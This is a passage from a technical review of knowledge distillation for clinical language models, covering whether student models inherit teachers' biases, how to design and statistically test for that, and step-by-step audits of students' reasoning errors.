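- **Distillation in steps:** the teacher trained a slightly smaller model, which trained a smaller one, and so on down to the student.
- **Teacher weights:** the student started from the teacher's own weights, or from its first few layers if the student was smaller.

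The table gives average differences in the spurious gap, in percentage points. Its last column compares distilled students with models of the same size that learned the task without a teacher.

| Training | Teacher and student | With and without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Better data | 8.2 | 0.5 |
| Distillation in steps | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Teacher weights | 11.5 | 2.0 |

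The ranking of the remedies is more trustworthy than the exact figures, which are slightly inconsistent. Under ordinary distillation, teachers and students differed by an average of 5.1 points on ordinary examples and 7.3 on misleading ones. Those differences could change the gap between the two types of example by at most 12.4 points, but the reported change is 12.7.

The last column suggests that much of the difference between teacher and student comes from the student's smaller size. Models of the same size did about equally well on misleading examples with or without a teacher. Distillation widened the gap between their accuracy on ordinary and misleading examples, mainly by raising accuracy on the ordinary ones.

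For a clinical developer, better data looks like the most promising remedy, such as data that includes enough men with a disease the teacher usually writes about in women. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, starting the student from the teacher's weights brought the smallest gain, and it would also create the shared starting point that makes subliminal learning possible. But the students they tested learned from the teacher's probabilities for each category, not from written reasoning.

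### An audit of models trained on reasoning traces

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) audited language models trained to reason in different ways, including four students that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model. One test asks the model whether it agrees with a prejudiced statement, such as "Rich people are smelly", and another language model judges whether the response is stereotyped. With a neutral prompt, the average rate of stereotyped responses was 4.91% for ordinary chat models and 10.50% for the distilled students.

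The results for individual models look quite different from that average. Each table cell gives the percentage rate for a chat model of the same size, then for the distilled student. The hostile prompts tell the model to ignore content rules and be offensive.

| Student | Neutral prompt | Hostile prompt | Hostile prompt naming a group to hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 16 → 39 | 6 → 25 | 5 → 23 |
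| Qwen, 7 billion | 2 → 2 | 0 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 79 → 22 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 | 65 → 54 |

Nearly all of the increase under neutral prompts comes from the smallest student. Under hostile prompts that name a group, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter students showed less stereotyping than the chat models. The result for the smallest student deserves attention because medical developers often choose students of 1 to 8 billion parameters, but it comes from a single model.

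Kini and colleagues suggest that distillation can propagate or amplify the teacher's biased associations. Their data cannot show this because they did not test the teacher, R1. Copying could plausibly explain the smallest student's 39% rate if R1's rate were 45%, but not if it were 2%.

DeepSeek trained its students from base models rather than chat models, and the base models had not yet had the training that teaches a chat model to avoid offensive answers. The smallest student may therefore have been more biased than the chat model even before it was trained on R1's traces.

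DeepScaleR, another model in the audit, was trained with reinforcement learning and gave stereotyped responses 43% of the time, 27 points more than the small Qwen chat model. But its developers built it from DeepSeek's smallest student, which already gave such responses 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for about 4 of the 27 points, and the starting model accounts for the rest.

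The s1.1 models give another reason to doubt that students simply copy their teacher's bias. Like DeepSeek's students, they were trained on R1's traces, but they had only about a thousand, compared with about 800,000 training examples for DeepSeek's students. The 1.5-billion-parameter s1.1 model gave stereotyped responses 15.6% of the time under the neutral prompt, almost the same as the chat model's 16%. A thousand traces may be too few to pass on a bias, or the increase in DeepSeek's smallest student may have had another cause.

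One possible cause of bias in the student is general drift, in which almost any further training can disturb habits the model learned earlier. *Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar effect in which distilled reasoning models returned to levels of bias about crime seen in much smaller models with less safety training. In that case the student has lost a restraint, and the teacher need not have had the bias.

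Kini and colleagues measured drift as the KL divergence between each reasoning model $P$ and its chat model $Q$:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)}\right]
$$

The divergence is how much higher a log-probability the reasoning model assigns to a response $y$ than the chat model does, averaged over the responses the reasoning model writes to a prompt $x$. Small differences per token add up over a long trace, so an average difference of 0.05 per token gives a divergence of 25 over 500 tokens.

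This measures how far a model has drifted, but not whether it drifted towards its teacher. It is also a poor predictor of stereotyping. On neutral ethics questions, the small s1.1 model had drifted much further than DeepSeek's smallest student (410 against 27), yet s1.1's rate of stereotyped responses had barely changed. Kini and colleagues did not measure drift on the stereotyping prompts.

A better way to estimate drift is to train a second copy of the student on the same prompts without the teacher. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) did this with small language models, training one copy on a teacher's answers, without reasoning traces, and the other on answers written by people. Rath then asked questions about two people that gave no basis for choosing between them, so the right answer was "unknown". When the original model reliably gave that answer, the distilled copy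 kept it a few percentage points less often than the copy trained on human answers.

Rath also found that some changes were due to chance. Rerunning an unchanged model with different random numbers turned from under 1% to 27% of its "unknown" answers into stereotyped ones, depending on the model. Auditors who compare one run of the original student with one run of the distilled student could mistake this variation for damage from distillation.

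Bias can also appear to shrink when a student model answers less often. On questions that contained enough information to answer, one of Rath's student models seemed to improve by 20 points, but it chose a person in only 60% of cases, compared with 99% for the original model. When Rath counted only the cases in which the model made a choice, the improvement fell below 5 points. A clinical student model that often replies "more information needed" could look fairer for the same reason.

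### How a student can beat its teacher

A student can be more accurate than its teacher because it learns from many of the teacher's attempts. If the heart attack teacher's errors were purely random and typically 0.10, the average of 100 estimates would typically be off by 0.01. The student can learn that average, while a clinician who asks the teacher once gets a single estimate that is typically off by 0.10.

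Training may also give the student information that the teacher lacks when answering alone. An answer filter keeps only the teacher's successful attempts for training, and the rare-disease student learned from traces written with access to the confirmed diagnosis.

In *Cognitive-Uncertainty Guided Knowledge Distillation for Accurate Classification of Student Misconceptions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a teacher model's probabilities and human labels to train models to classify the mistakes in school pupils' explanations of mathematics answers. They gave the models extra training on hard or uncertain examples and varied the weight given to the human labels.

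On a dataset of 36,695 explanations, the distilled student with 4 billion parameters was 92.0% accurate, compared with 90.1% for its 72-billion-parameter teacher. The same model reached 89.9% when it learned from the human labels alone, so the labels and the teacher both helped. Two other small students were also more accurate than the teacher.

On a separate algebra test, the student scored 84.38% and the teacher 81.25%. The difference may be a single question, since the scores match 27 and 26 correct answers out of 32. The student and teacher are again classifiers, although the researchers built them from language models.

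A student can be more accurate overall than its teacher and just as biased. In the heart attack example, averaging enough traces would remove nearly all of the student's error for men but leave its estimate for women 0.15 too low.

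## Testing whether a student's bias came from its teacher

A student and its teacher can share a bias even if neither influenced the other. To find out whether the student got it from the teacher's traces, a developer has to change the teacher, keep everything else the same, and see whether the student's bias changes.

### Why a shared bias does not prove inheritance

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which contain the same stereotypes and errors of judgement. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes two other causes of bias that unrelated models can share. Most models process each word using only the words before it, which can make them too sensitive to the order of information, whatever their training data. Companies also tune models towards answers preferred by human raters, who have biases themselves.

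Two models that both get a four-option question wrong would pick the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' wrong answers match substantially more often when the models are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. Developers usually choose an accurate teacher, so they should expect it to share some errors with other accurate models even without distillation.

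Some of these biases appear very early in training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. It measured whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence like "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" than to the same sentence with "diligent". In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, the initial training on general text, and changed little overall after that. The preference tended to be stronger when the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text. Two models trained on similar text could therefore develop similar stereotypes.

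A comparison between students of different teachers can also be harder to interpret if one teacher learned from the other. Yamamoto and Wainwright mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek used ChatGPT as a teacher. If that is true, the two models may share biases, and a bias found in students of both could still be inherited.

### The cross-tuning experiment

Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, to test whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from later fine-tuning. They call this method cross-tuning. Both models have public training data and recipes, and they had opposite biases on some tests. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the original fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32.

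OLMo's usual fine-tuning data was Tulu-2, a set of conversations with an assistant. T5's was Flan, which covers more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, then fine-tuned each model on each dataset with LoRA. They did this with three random seeds, which are numbers that set the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 12 models for 32 biases, 30 of which came from a benchmark of management decisions with 1,000 test cases per bias.

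The table gives the average score over three seeds for three of the biases.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 data | OLMo, Flan data | T5, Tulu-2 data | T5, Flan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias barely changed with the training data, and anchoring was higher in T5 with either dataset. Loss aversion instead followed the dataset, appearing in both models after training on Tulu-2 and in neither after Flan. With 32 biases and only three seeds, a few could follow the data by chance, so the overall pattern matters more than the result for any one bias.

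To measure the overall pattern, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and checked which models lay close together. The silhouette score compares a model's average distance to others in its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$
s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}
$$

The average over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and near 0 when the grouping explains nothing. Grouping the models by pretraining gave an average of 0.104, grouping them by fine-tuning data gave 0.028, and random groupings averaged 0.014. Only the grouping by pretraining was statistically significant.

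The pretraining effect was clear but modest. Models with the same pretraining were about 11% closer together than models with different pretraining, and models with the same fine-tuning data were about 4% closer. When the researchers used scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for fine-tuning data. Both were significant, so fine-tuning data also had some effect on the biases.

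The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had built from Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. This replication helps because OLMo and T5 differ in both pretraining text and architecture, so the main experiment alone can't separate the two effects.

All four base models are old, and they were fine-tuned on instructions and responses. Training on long reasoning traces may override more of a student's original biases, just as it nearly eliminated the student's backtracking in the chemistry experiment by Aneesh and colleagues.

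### How ordinary fine-tuning can increase bias

A bias can also increase during fine-tuning without a biased teacher. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied cues such as "I think the answer is B", which resemble the added sentences in BiasMedQA. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without such cues. In chat format, the model then followed misleading cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 coding examples instead had about the same effect.

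The researchers traced much of this behaviour to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. The heads already existed in the base model, and fine-tuning made them active in chat format. When they reset eight of these heads to their values without the cue, 54–73% of the switched answers went back to the correct option, compared with at most 3% when they reset random heads. Training on traces from an unbiased teacher could plausibly have a similar effect on a student that has never had chat training.

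The original student's bias is hard to measure in chat format if the student is a base model. Most of the base models tested rarely answered correctly in that format, even without a cue, so they had few correct answers to abandon and looked resistant to cues. In plain text, which worked for both versions, fine-tuning significantly reduced the effect of cues in four of six models. A developer who starts from a base model should therefore test it in plain text as well. Otherwise, they may blame distillation for a bias the model already had.

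The wording of a test can mislead in a similar way. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that repeatedly get the same answer when many would do. When they asked a fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B for a random popular butterfly, it always answered with the monarch, and it still did in 93% of everyday scenarios that asked for the same thing. When they asked for a random number, it answered 42 in 73% of attempts but in only 13% of everyday scenarios that asked for one.

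Fine-tuning raised the share of prompts with a repeated answer from 17.8% to 35.8%, but the share whose answer stayed the same when the prompt was reworded rose only from 9.8% to 10.8%. These answers are preferences rather than clinical errors, but a test of anchoring that uses just one misleading sentence could similarly detect a reaction to that sentence without showing whether the student anchors more generally.

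### Designing the test

The comparison outlined in the first section needs three kinds of student:

- the original student, before any distillation
- students trained on traces from a biased teacher
- students trained on traces from a less biased teacher, written for the same cases

It is better to use two versions of the same model as teachers, one with a bias that the developer has deliberately added. BiasMedQA scores could help to choose two commercial models instead, but those differ in much more than bias. For example, one may write longer traces or know more medicine.

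*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes how to train clinical models to have specific biases. One of its models learns to choose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and another to choose a low dose when the patient is Asian. For each bias, the researchers used 1,500 cases with the relevant feature and 500 counterfactual cases without it. They trained the models only on answers, so a developer would need to check how the bias affects a model's reasoning before using it as a teacher.

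Both teachers should get the same questions and the same prompt. The simplest way to give the students identical cases is to keep only the questions that both teachers answer correctly. Like any answer filter, this can hide a bias, so the developer should record how many cases it removes and test the remaining traces for bias. The traces should also be similar in length and layout, because Dang and colleagues' format-matched control showed that length and layout alone can change a student's behaviour.

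The students then answer new cases with and without the biasing element. For demographic bias, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) offers a good template. It presents each case with eight patient identities, covering four races and two sexes, and keeps every other word the same. One version states race and sex directly, and another implies them only through the patient's name. Repeating some cases unchanged shows how often answers vary on their own.

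The developer can also vary the amount of biased data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, introduced the term "bias inheritance" and trained models on different mixtures of real and model-written data. For distillation, the developer could train separate students with 0%, 50% and 100% of their traces from the biased teacher and the rest from the other teacher. If the students' bias rises with that share, it is more likely to have come from the biased teacher.

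### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests how much the diagnosis changes when someone who hasn't examined the patient makes a suggestion. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Original student | 0.05 |
| Biased teacher | 0.25 |
| Less biased teacher | 0.05 |
| Student of the biased teacher | 0.14 |
| Student of the less biased teacher | 0.10 |

The biased teacher's student scores 0.09 higher than the original student. The other student also rose, by 0.05, although its teacher was no more biased than the original student. That part of the rise is general, because it came from the training and not from the biased teacher's bias. The remaining 0.04 is specific to the biased teacher:

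$$
\underbrace{0.14-0.05}_{\text{total rise } 0.09}
=
\underbrace{0.10-0.05}_{\text{general } 0.05}
+
\underbrace{0.14-0.10}_{\text{teacher-specific } 0.04}
$$

The teachers' scores differed by 0.20 and their students' by 0.04, so one fifth of the difference passed on:

$$
\text{share passed on} = \frac{0.14-0.10}{0.25-0.05} = 0.20
$$

Without the second student, the developer would probably blame the biased teacher for the whole 0.09 increase. Someone who compared only the biased teacher with its student would see the score fall from 0.25 to 0.14 and might conclude that distillation had reduced the bias, even though it nearly tripled the student's original score.

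The split is easiest to interpret when the less biased teacher has the same score as the original student, 0.05, but an exact match isn't necessary. If that teacher scored 0.15 and also passed on a fifth of its excess bias, its student would score 0.12. The two students would then differ by only 0.02, which would understate the effect of the biased teacher. Dividing that difference by the 0.10 difference between the teachers would still give one fifth.

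### Confidence intervals and training seeds

The difference of 0.04 needs a confidence interval. Suppose the developer trains one student per teacher and tests both on 4,000 matched cases. Without the suggestion, each gives the suggested diagnosis in 12% of cases. With it, the biased teacher's student does so in 26% and the other student in 22%. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the margins of error for the two students' scores, from the formula given earlier for a teacher's profile, the margin for their difference is

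$$
\sqrt{m_A^2+m_B^2} = \sqrt{0.017^2+0.016^2} \approx 0.024
$$

The 95% interval, 0.016 to 0.064, excludes zero, so the effect looks real for these two students. But the interval only accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test cases, and training the students again with different seeds could give different scores.

Suppose the developer repeats the training until there are five students per teacher, with these scores:

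| Teacher | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Less biased | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The averages haven't changed, but run 4 alone would suggest that 60% of the teachers' difference passed on, while run 5 would suggest that none did. The standard deviation across runs is about 0.044 for each teacher. With five runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is

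$$
0.04 \pm 2.31\sqrt{\frac{0.044^2+0.044^2}{5}} \approx 0.04 \pm 0.064
$$

This interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10, so the evidence is consistent with students inheriting anything from none to about half of the difference between their teachers. Adding test cases would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from training.

Real seed variation can be larger than this. In the cross-tuning experiment, OLMo's anchoring scores after training on Tulu-2 with three seeds were 0.14, −0.03 and 0.02, a standard deviation of 0.09. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 45% or 46% every time, so the differences in anchoring could not be detected from accuracy. Itzhak and colleagues got more stable patterns by averaging over seeds.

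*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) compared the variation between training seeds with the uncertainty within a single run, using a speech recognition model trained with six seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, while the 95% interval for one run was 1.76 points wide. On a related measure of differences between accents, using nearly four times as many recordings made the interval nine times narrower but barely changed the variation between seeds.

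They suggest that a difference between two single runs should exceed 2.77 standard deviations before anyone interprets it. The multiplier is $1.96\sqrt{2}$ because both runs vary. In the invented example, the threshold is about 0.12, three times the difference the developer is trying to detect.

Seeds don't always matter this much. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measured bias from a model's internal activity and found standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.024 across three seeds, compared with a difference of 0.38 between two training datasets. A developer therefore has to measure the variation for each bias. An overall score can also understate this variation. Among ten models that differed only in their pretraining seed, Yahia and colleagues found a range of 3.9 points in overall stereotyping but 19.4 points in stereotypes about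 physical appearance.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.04, the developer in the example would need about 20 students per teacher. If the standard deviation were 0.09, as it was for OLMo's anchoring, the developer would need about 80 per teacher. The test would require fewer students if one teacher had a stronger bias. If the teachers' scores differed by 0.60 and the students still inherited a fifth of that difference, the students' scores would differ by 0.12, and about ten students per teacher would be enough even with a standard deviation of 0.09.

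### The closest completed test

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) ran much of this test on a tendency unrelated to medicine. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. These two versions and the unmodified teacher wrote reasoning for ordinary science and knowledge questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher version had answered correctly, so the students trained on identical questions, and none of the traces contained harmful requests.

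The students were tested on workplace decisions in which achieving a goal could hurt someone. The table shows how often each model avoided the harm.

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Difference in points | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 | |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 | 0.88 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 | 0.75 |

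Each share in the last column is the students' difference divided by the teachers' difference. The shares are much higher than the invented one fifth. The Granite result stands out because its teacher belongs to a different model family, and preferences rarely passed between families in the experiments with number lists. Ordinary reasoning text may carry more of a teacher's tendencies than number lists do, although Granite showed little difference when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with Mistral teachers.

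They also tested whether the difference came from the divergence tokens described earlier, where the two teachers would write different words. Excluding these tokens, about 2% of the text, from the training loss reduced the difference between the Granite students from 23.5 points to 9.5, while excluding the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it. For the Qwen students, excluding the divergence tokens reduced the difference from 27.7 points to 19.6. This is good evidence that the teacher's text caused the difference.

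The researchers deliberately trained the tendency into the teachers, and a bias that arose without such training may pass to students differently. Their significance tests compare answers to the same scenarios, so the tests don't measure how much the results would vary if another student were trained.

Some evidence comes from teachers without a deliberately added bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained copies of the same student to judge the quality of other models' answers, using reasoning from a different teacher for each copy, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The students ended up with different bias scores, but all were less biased than a version trained without any reasoning. The choice of teacher clearly mattered, but we can't tell from these differences alone whether the students copied their teachers' biases or learned to judge better from clearer reasoning.

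### Direct tests on clinical students

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test for cognitive or demographic bias in a clinical student model. The closest studies each lack at least one essential comparison.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's age or sex in medical exam questions and measured how much each model's accuracy varied between versions. The average gap over four sets of questions was 0.11 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.09 for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, and 0.26 for a student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. These results alone do not establish that R1 passed on a demographic bias.

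However, the study didn't test R1, and the 0.26 is unreliable. Outside MedQA, the researchers could change the patient's age or sex in only 3–30% of questions. With 200 questions in each set, 3% is six questions, so one different answer could change the accuracy by 17 percentage points. Xu, Gao and colleagues therefore interpret only the MedQA gaps, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.07 across the models they compared.

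Three experiments from earlier sections each used part of this design. Jiang and colleagues tested all three models but measured factual errors rather than bias. Kini and colleagues found more stereotyping after distillation but did not test the teacher. Singh and colleagues traced the "ground truth" habit to the training data, but it came from the teacher's prompt rather than the teacher's own bias.

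*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) compared demographic gaps in teachers and students on eight health datasets. Students built from decision trees had slightly smaller gaps than their teachers, by 0.013 on one measure and 0.014 on another. These models predict outcomes from tables of patient data and don't produce written reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about language models that learn from a teacher's explanations.

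Building on existing methods, a developer could test for inherited bias directly in a clinical setting by adding a known bias to one copy of a medical teacher model. The biased and unmodified copies would write reasoning traces for the same cases, and the developer would train students on each set and test them on matched patients. The main expense would be training enough students to tell inherited bias from variation between random seeds, though LoRA makes each run cheaper.

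## Auditing the student's reasoning step by step

Student models make some errors that their teachers do not. These errors can also occur in the reasoning before a correct final answer, where the usual accuracy tests miss them. *Critique of impure reason* criticises medical evaluations for relying on such tests. To find these errors, a developer has to check the reasoning trace one step at a time. Jiang and colleagues did this in May 2026 and described their audit in enough detail for others to repeat it.

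### How the audit works

The student was Qwen3-8B, trained on 20,356 traces from DeepSeek-V3.2. The original student, the distilled student and the teacher each answered the 1,273 MedQA test questions, and the audit covered one trace per question from each model.

A program first splits every trace into steps. In a numbered list, the text from one number to the next is a step. If the trace has no numbered list, each paragraph of at least 30 characters is a step. The program drops headings and keeps at most 12 steps per trace.

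Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then judges each step separately. Its prompt contains the question, the four options, the correct answer and one step, but not the rest of the trace, so a persuasive overall argument can't sway the verdict. The judge's instructions are to ignore tone, fluency and hedging words such as "may", and to decide only whether the factual content is wrong. The judge labels the step correct, error or uncertain. One false claim is enough for an error label, for example if the step rules out a disease only because the patient lacks a common but non-essential symptom.

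The step-error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

$$
\text{step-error rate} = \frac{n_{\text{error}}}{n_{\text{error}}+n_{\text{correct}}}
$$

| | Original student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 7,081 | 4,058 | 5,700 |
| Steps with an error | 3,117 | 4,113 | 1,194 |
| Uncertain steps | 997 | 791 | 301 |
| Step-error rate | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |

Half of the judged steps in the distilled student's reasoning contained an error, even though its accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.1% after training. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy by sampling 64 answers to each question and taking the most common one.

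The distilled student's traces were also shorter, with the average number of correct steps falling from 5.6 to 3.2 while the number of steps with an error rose from 2.4 to 3.2. The share of steps with an error rose by at least 10 percentage points at every position in the trace, so the result can't be explained by the student merely leaving out introductions that restate the patient's history. That omission could be harmless, but it would still raise the overall error rate because early steps are easier to get right. In the original student's traces, only 8.9% of steps in the first fifth contained an error, compared with 46.0% in the last fifth.

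The rates in the table pool all steps, so questions with long traces count for more. Jiang and colleagues also calculated the rise for each question and averaged the results, which gave 16.1 points (95% interval 14.5 to 17.7).

In the kidney question from the first section, the distilled student confused diluting urine with concentrating it. Errors like this can be serious. A patient who can't dilute urine retains water, which can make blood sodium too low, while one who can't concentrate it loses water, which can make blood sodium too high.

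### Checking the judge

A model judge may have its own faults, so Jiang and colleagues repeated the audit with other judges and with two clinicians. The table gives the step-error rates in per cent.

| Judge | Original student | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 without the correct answer | 28.8 | 46.2 | not tested |
| GLM-4-32B | 9.7 | 17.3 | 6.9 |
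| GLM-4-32B, not told to ignore style | 11.6 | 26.0 | 6.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2 | 26.0 | 12.7 |
| First clinician | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Second clinician | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

Every judge found more errors after distillation, and the judges that rated the teacher's traces found the fewest errors there. The absolute error rates vary too much to estimate how often the student is wrong.

The most important check comes from the clinicians, who independently labelled the same 450 steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written a step or how Kimi-K2.6 had judged it. Their labels matched on 81.6% of the steps. Most of the errors they marked were medically false or clinically critical, including 48 of the 53 that the first clinician found in the distilled student's steps.

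But their sample was small. For a simple random sample of 150 steps per model, the margin of error on the 13-point rise would be about 10 points either way. Having a second clinician doesn't reduce that uncertainty much, because both read the same steps. The clinicians' labels are good evidence that the error rate rose, but they give only a rough estimate of how much.

The two smaller judges provide weaker evidence than the table suggests because they rated 52–76% of steps as uncertain, compared with 4–9% for Kimi-K2.6. If all of Hunyuan's uncertain steps were correct, the rise under that judge would shrink to 0.25 points.

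Writing style also affected the verdicts. The instruction to ignore style cut the rise under GLM-4-32B almost in half, from 14.3 points to 7.7. The original student tends to write numbered outlines and the distilled student smoother prose, so Jiang and colleagues had Kimi-K2.6 swap the two styles and judge the steps again. The average rise was 18.6 points, though this check is not fully independent because the same model did the rewriting and the judging. Splitting all traces by sentence gave a rise of 13.4 points, and splitting them into blocks with a fixed number of words gave 15.2.

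The effect also remained when the audit was restricted to correct answers. On the 784 questions that both students answered correctly in the audited traces, the step-error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Developers who use such a student as the next teacher and filter its traces only by whether the answer is correct would pass on many of these errors.

Jiang and colleagues retrained the student without the 870 answer-shown traces. On the first 500 test questions, the average rise dropped from 16.0 points to 11.8. The hindsight problem may explain why so few traces had such a large effect. But the teacher saw the answer only after five wrong attempts in a row, so removing these traces also removed its explanations of the hardest questions. Each student was trained only once, so some of the 4.2-point difference could come from the training seed.

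### Other students and subjects

Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other students, using 500 MedQA questions for each. Accuracy here comes from a single answer per question.

| Student | Accuracy before and after | Step-error rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 74.4% | 29.7% → 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |
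| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |

The larger Qwen students declined much less, which makes sense if they have more of the medical knowledge that the teacher's style of explanation requires. Mistral-7B, the weakest student, appeared to improve. Jiang and colleagues think it had so much to learn that the traces taught it skills it lacked.

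The Mistral improvement depends on how one treats uncertain steps, though. The judge was uncertain about 0.1% of the steps before distillation and 14.9% after. If all of those steps contained errors, the error rate would be about 57% before and after. Mistral's traces also rarely had numbered steps, which made them harder to split into steps consistently.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) supports the idea that a weak student can gain knowledge from reasoning traces. The study fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,000 medical traces. It used GPT-4o to extract the medical claim from each step of the student's reasoning and check it against textbooks. The share of steps that agreed with the textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4% after fine-tuning.

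They also measured how much each step raised the probability of the correct answer. That gain fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on their scale, so although the steps contained more correct medicine, they contributed less to solving the question. These results show that training on medical traces doesn't necessarily make a student's factual claims less accurate. They don't directly contradict the Jiang audit, which used a different starting model and a different method of checking.

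The effect also depends on the subject. Jiang and colleagues used the student trained on MedQA for the two medical tests below. They trained separate students for mathematics and science on traces from those subjects.

| Test | Accuracy before and after | Original student's step errors | Distilled student's step errors | Teacher's step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, Indian medical entrance exams | 59.6% → 59.4% | 32.2% | 49.5% | not reported |
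| MedBullets5, harder patient cases | 53.4% → 57.4% | 65.5% | 78.4% | 44.3% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 92.4% → 92.6% | 6.7% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| ARC-Challenge, school science | 92.6% → 94.6% | 9.2% | 8.6% | not reported |

On MedMCQA, the student's reasoning got worse without any gain in accuracy. The MedBullets5 rates are high partly because the researchers split those traces into groups of sentences, and each group can contain several claims.

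The effect largely disappeared on ARC-Challenge, where explanations are short and closely tied to the answer. A medical answer constrains its explanation much less.

### Copied errors and errors created by imitation

The distilled student's step-error rate on MedQA was 50%, compared with about 17% for the teacher and about 31% for the original student. Partial learning of the teacher's knowledge should have put the distilled student's rate between those two. Its error rate was also well above both when clinicians labeled the steps.

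The experiment with a weaker teacher supports the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues trained another Qwen3-8B student on traces from Qwen3-14B, whose own step-error rate in the earlier table is 31.5%, almost twice DeepSeek's. If students mainly copied errors, this student should have had a higher error rate than DeepSeek's student, but its rate was lower, at 41.1% compared with 50.3%. With Hunyuan-A13B as the judge, the two students were practically tied, at 26.4% and 26.0%, so it isn't certain that a weaker teacher does less damage. But no judge found the clear increase we would expect from copying.

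The student most likely learned what an expert's explanation looks like without learning enough medicine to write one. If a teacher rules out every wrong option by citing a specific laboratory finding, the student learns to do the same, and when it hasn't learned the right finding, it still produces something that fits the pattern.

The mathematics result is harder to attribute to one cause. The teacher's mathematics traces had a higher error rate (8.8%) than the original student's (6.7%), so copying could account for up to 2.1 points of the 4.6-point rise.

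Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the distilled student picks an answer first and then invents reasons for it. The probability of the student's eventual answer, measured before it had written any reasoning, fell from 0.75 to 0.64 after distillation. The student also settled on its answer slightly later in the trace. Both changes are the opposite of what one would expect from a student that rationalises.

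*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes a related problem in general-purpose models. Among questions that students got right before distillation and wrong afterward, invented facts were most common when the question required knowledge the student lacked. The paper attributes these invented facts to overconfidence passed on by the teacher, so the student may copy the teacher's confidence but make up the false facts on its own.

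On reasoning tasks, some students reached the right answer, then started an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong one. When the researchers gave the teacher the same partial solution, the teacher stayed correct 89–95% of the time. This test helps separate errors inherited from the teacher from those the student introduced, because a teacher that continues correctly from the student's text is unlikely to be the source of the mistake.

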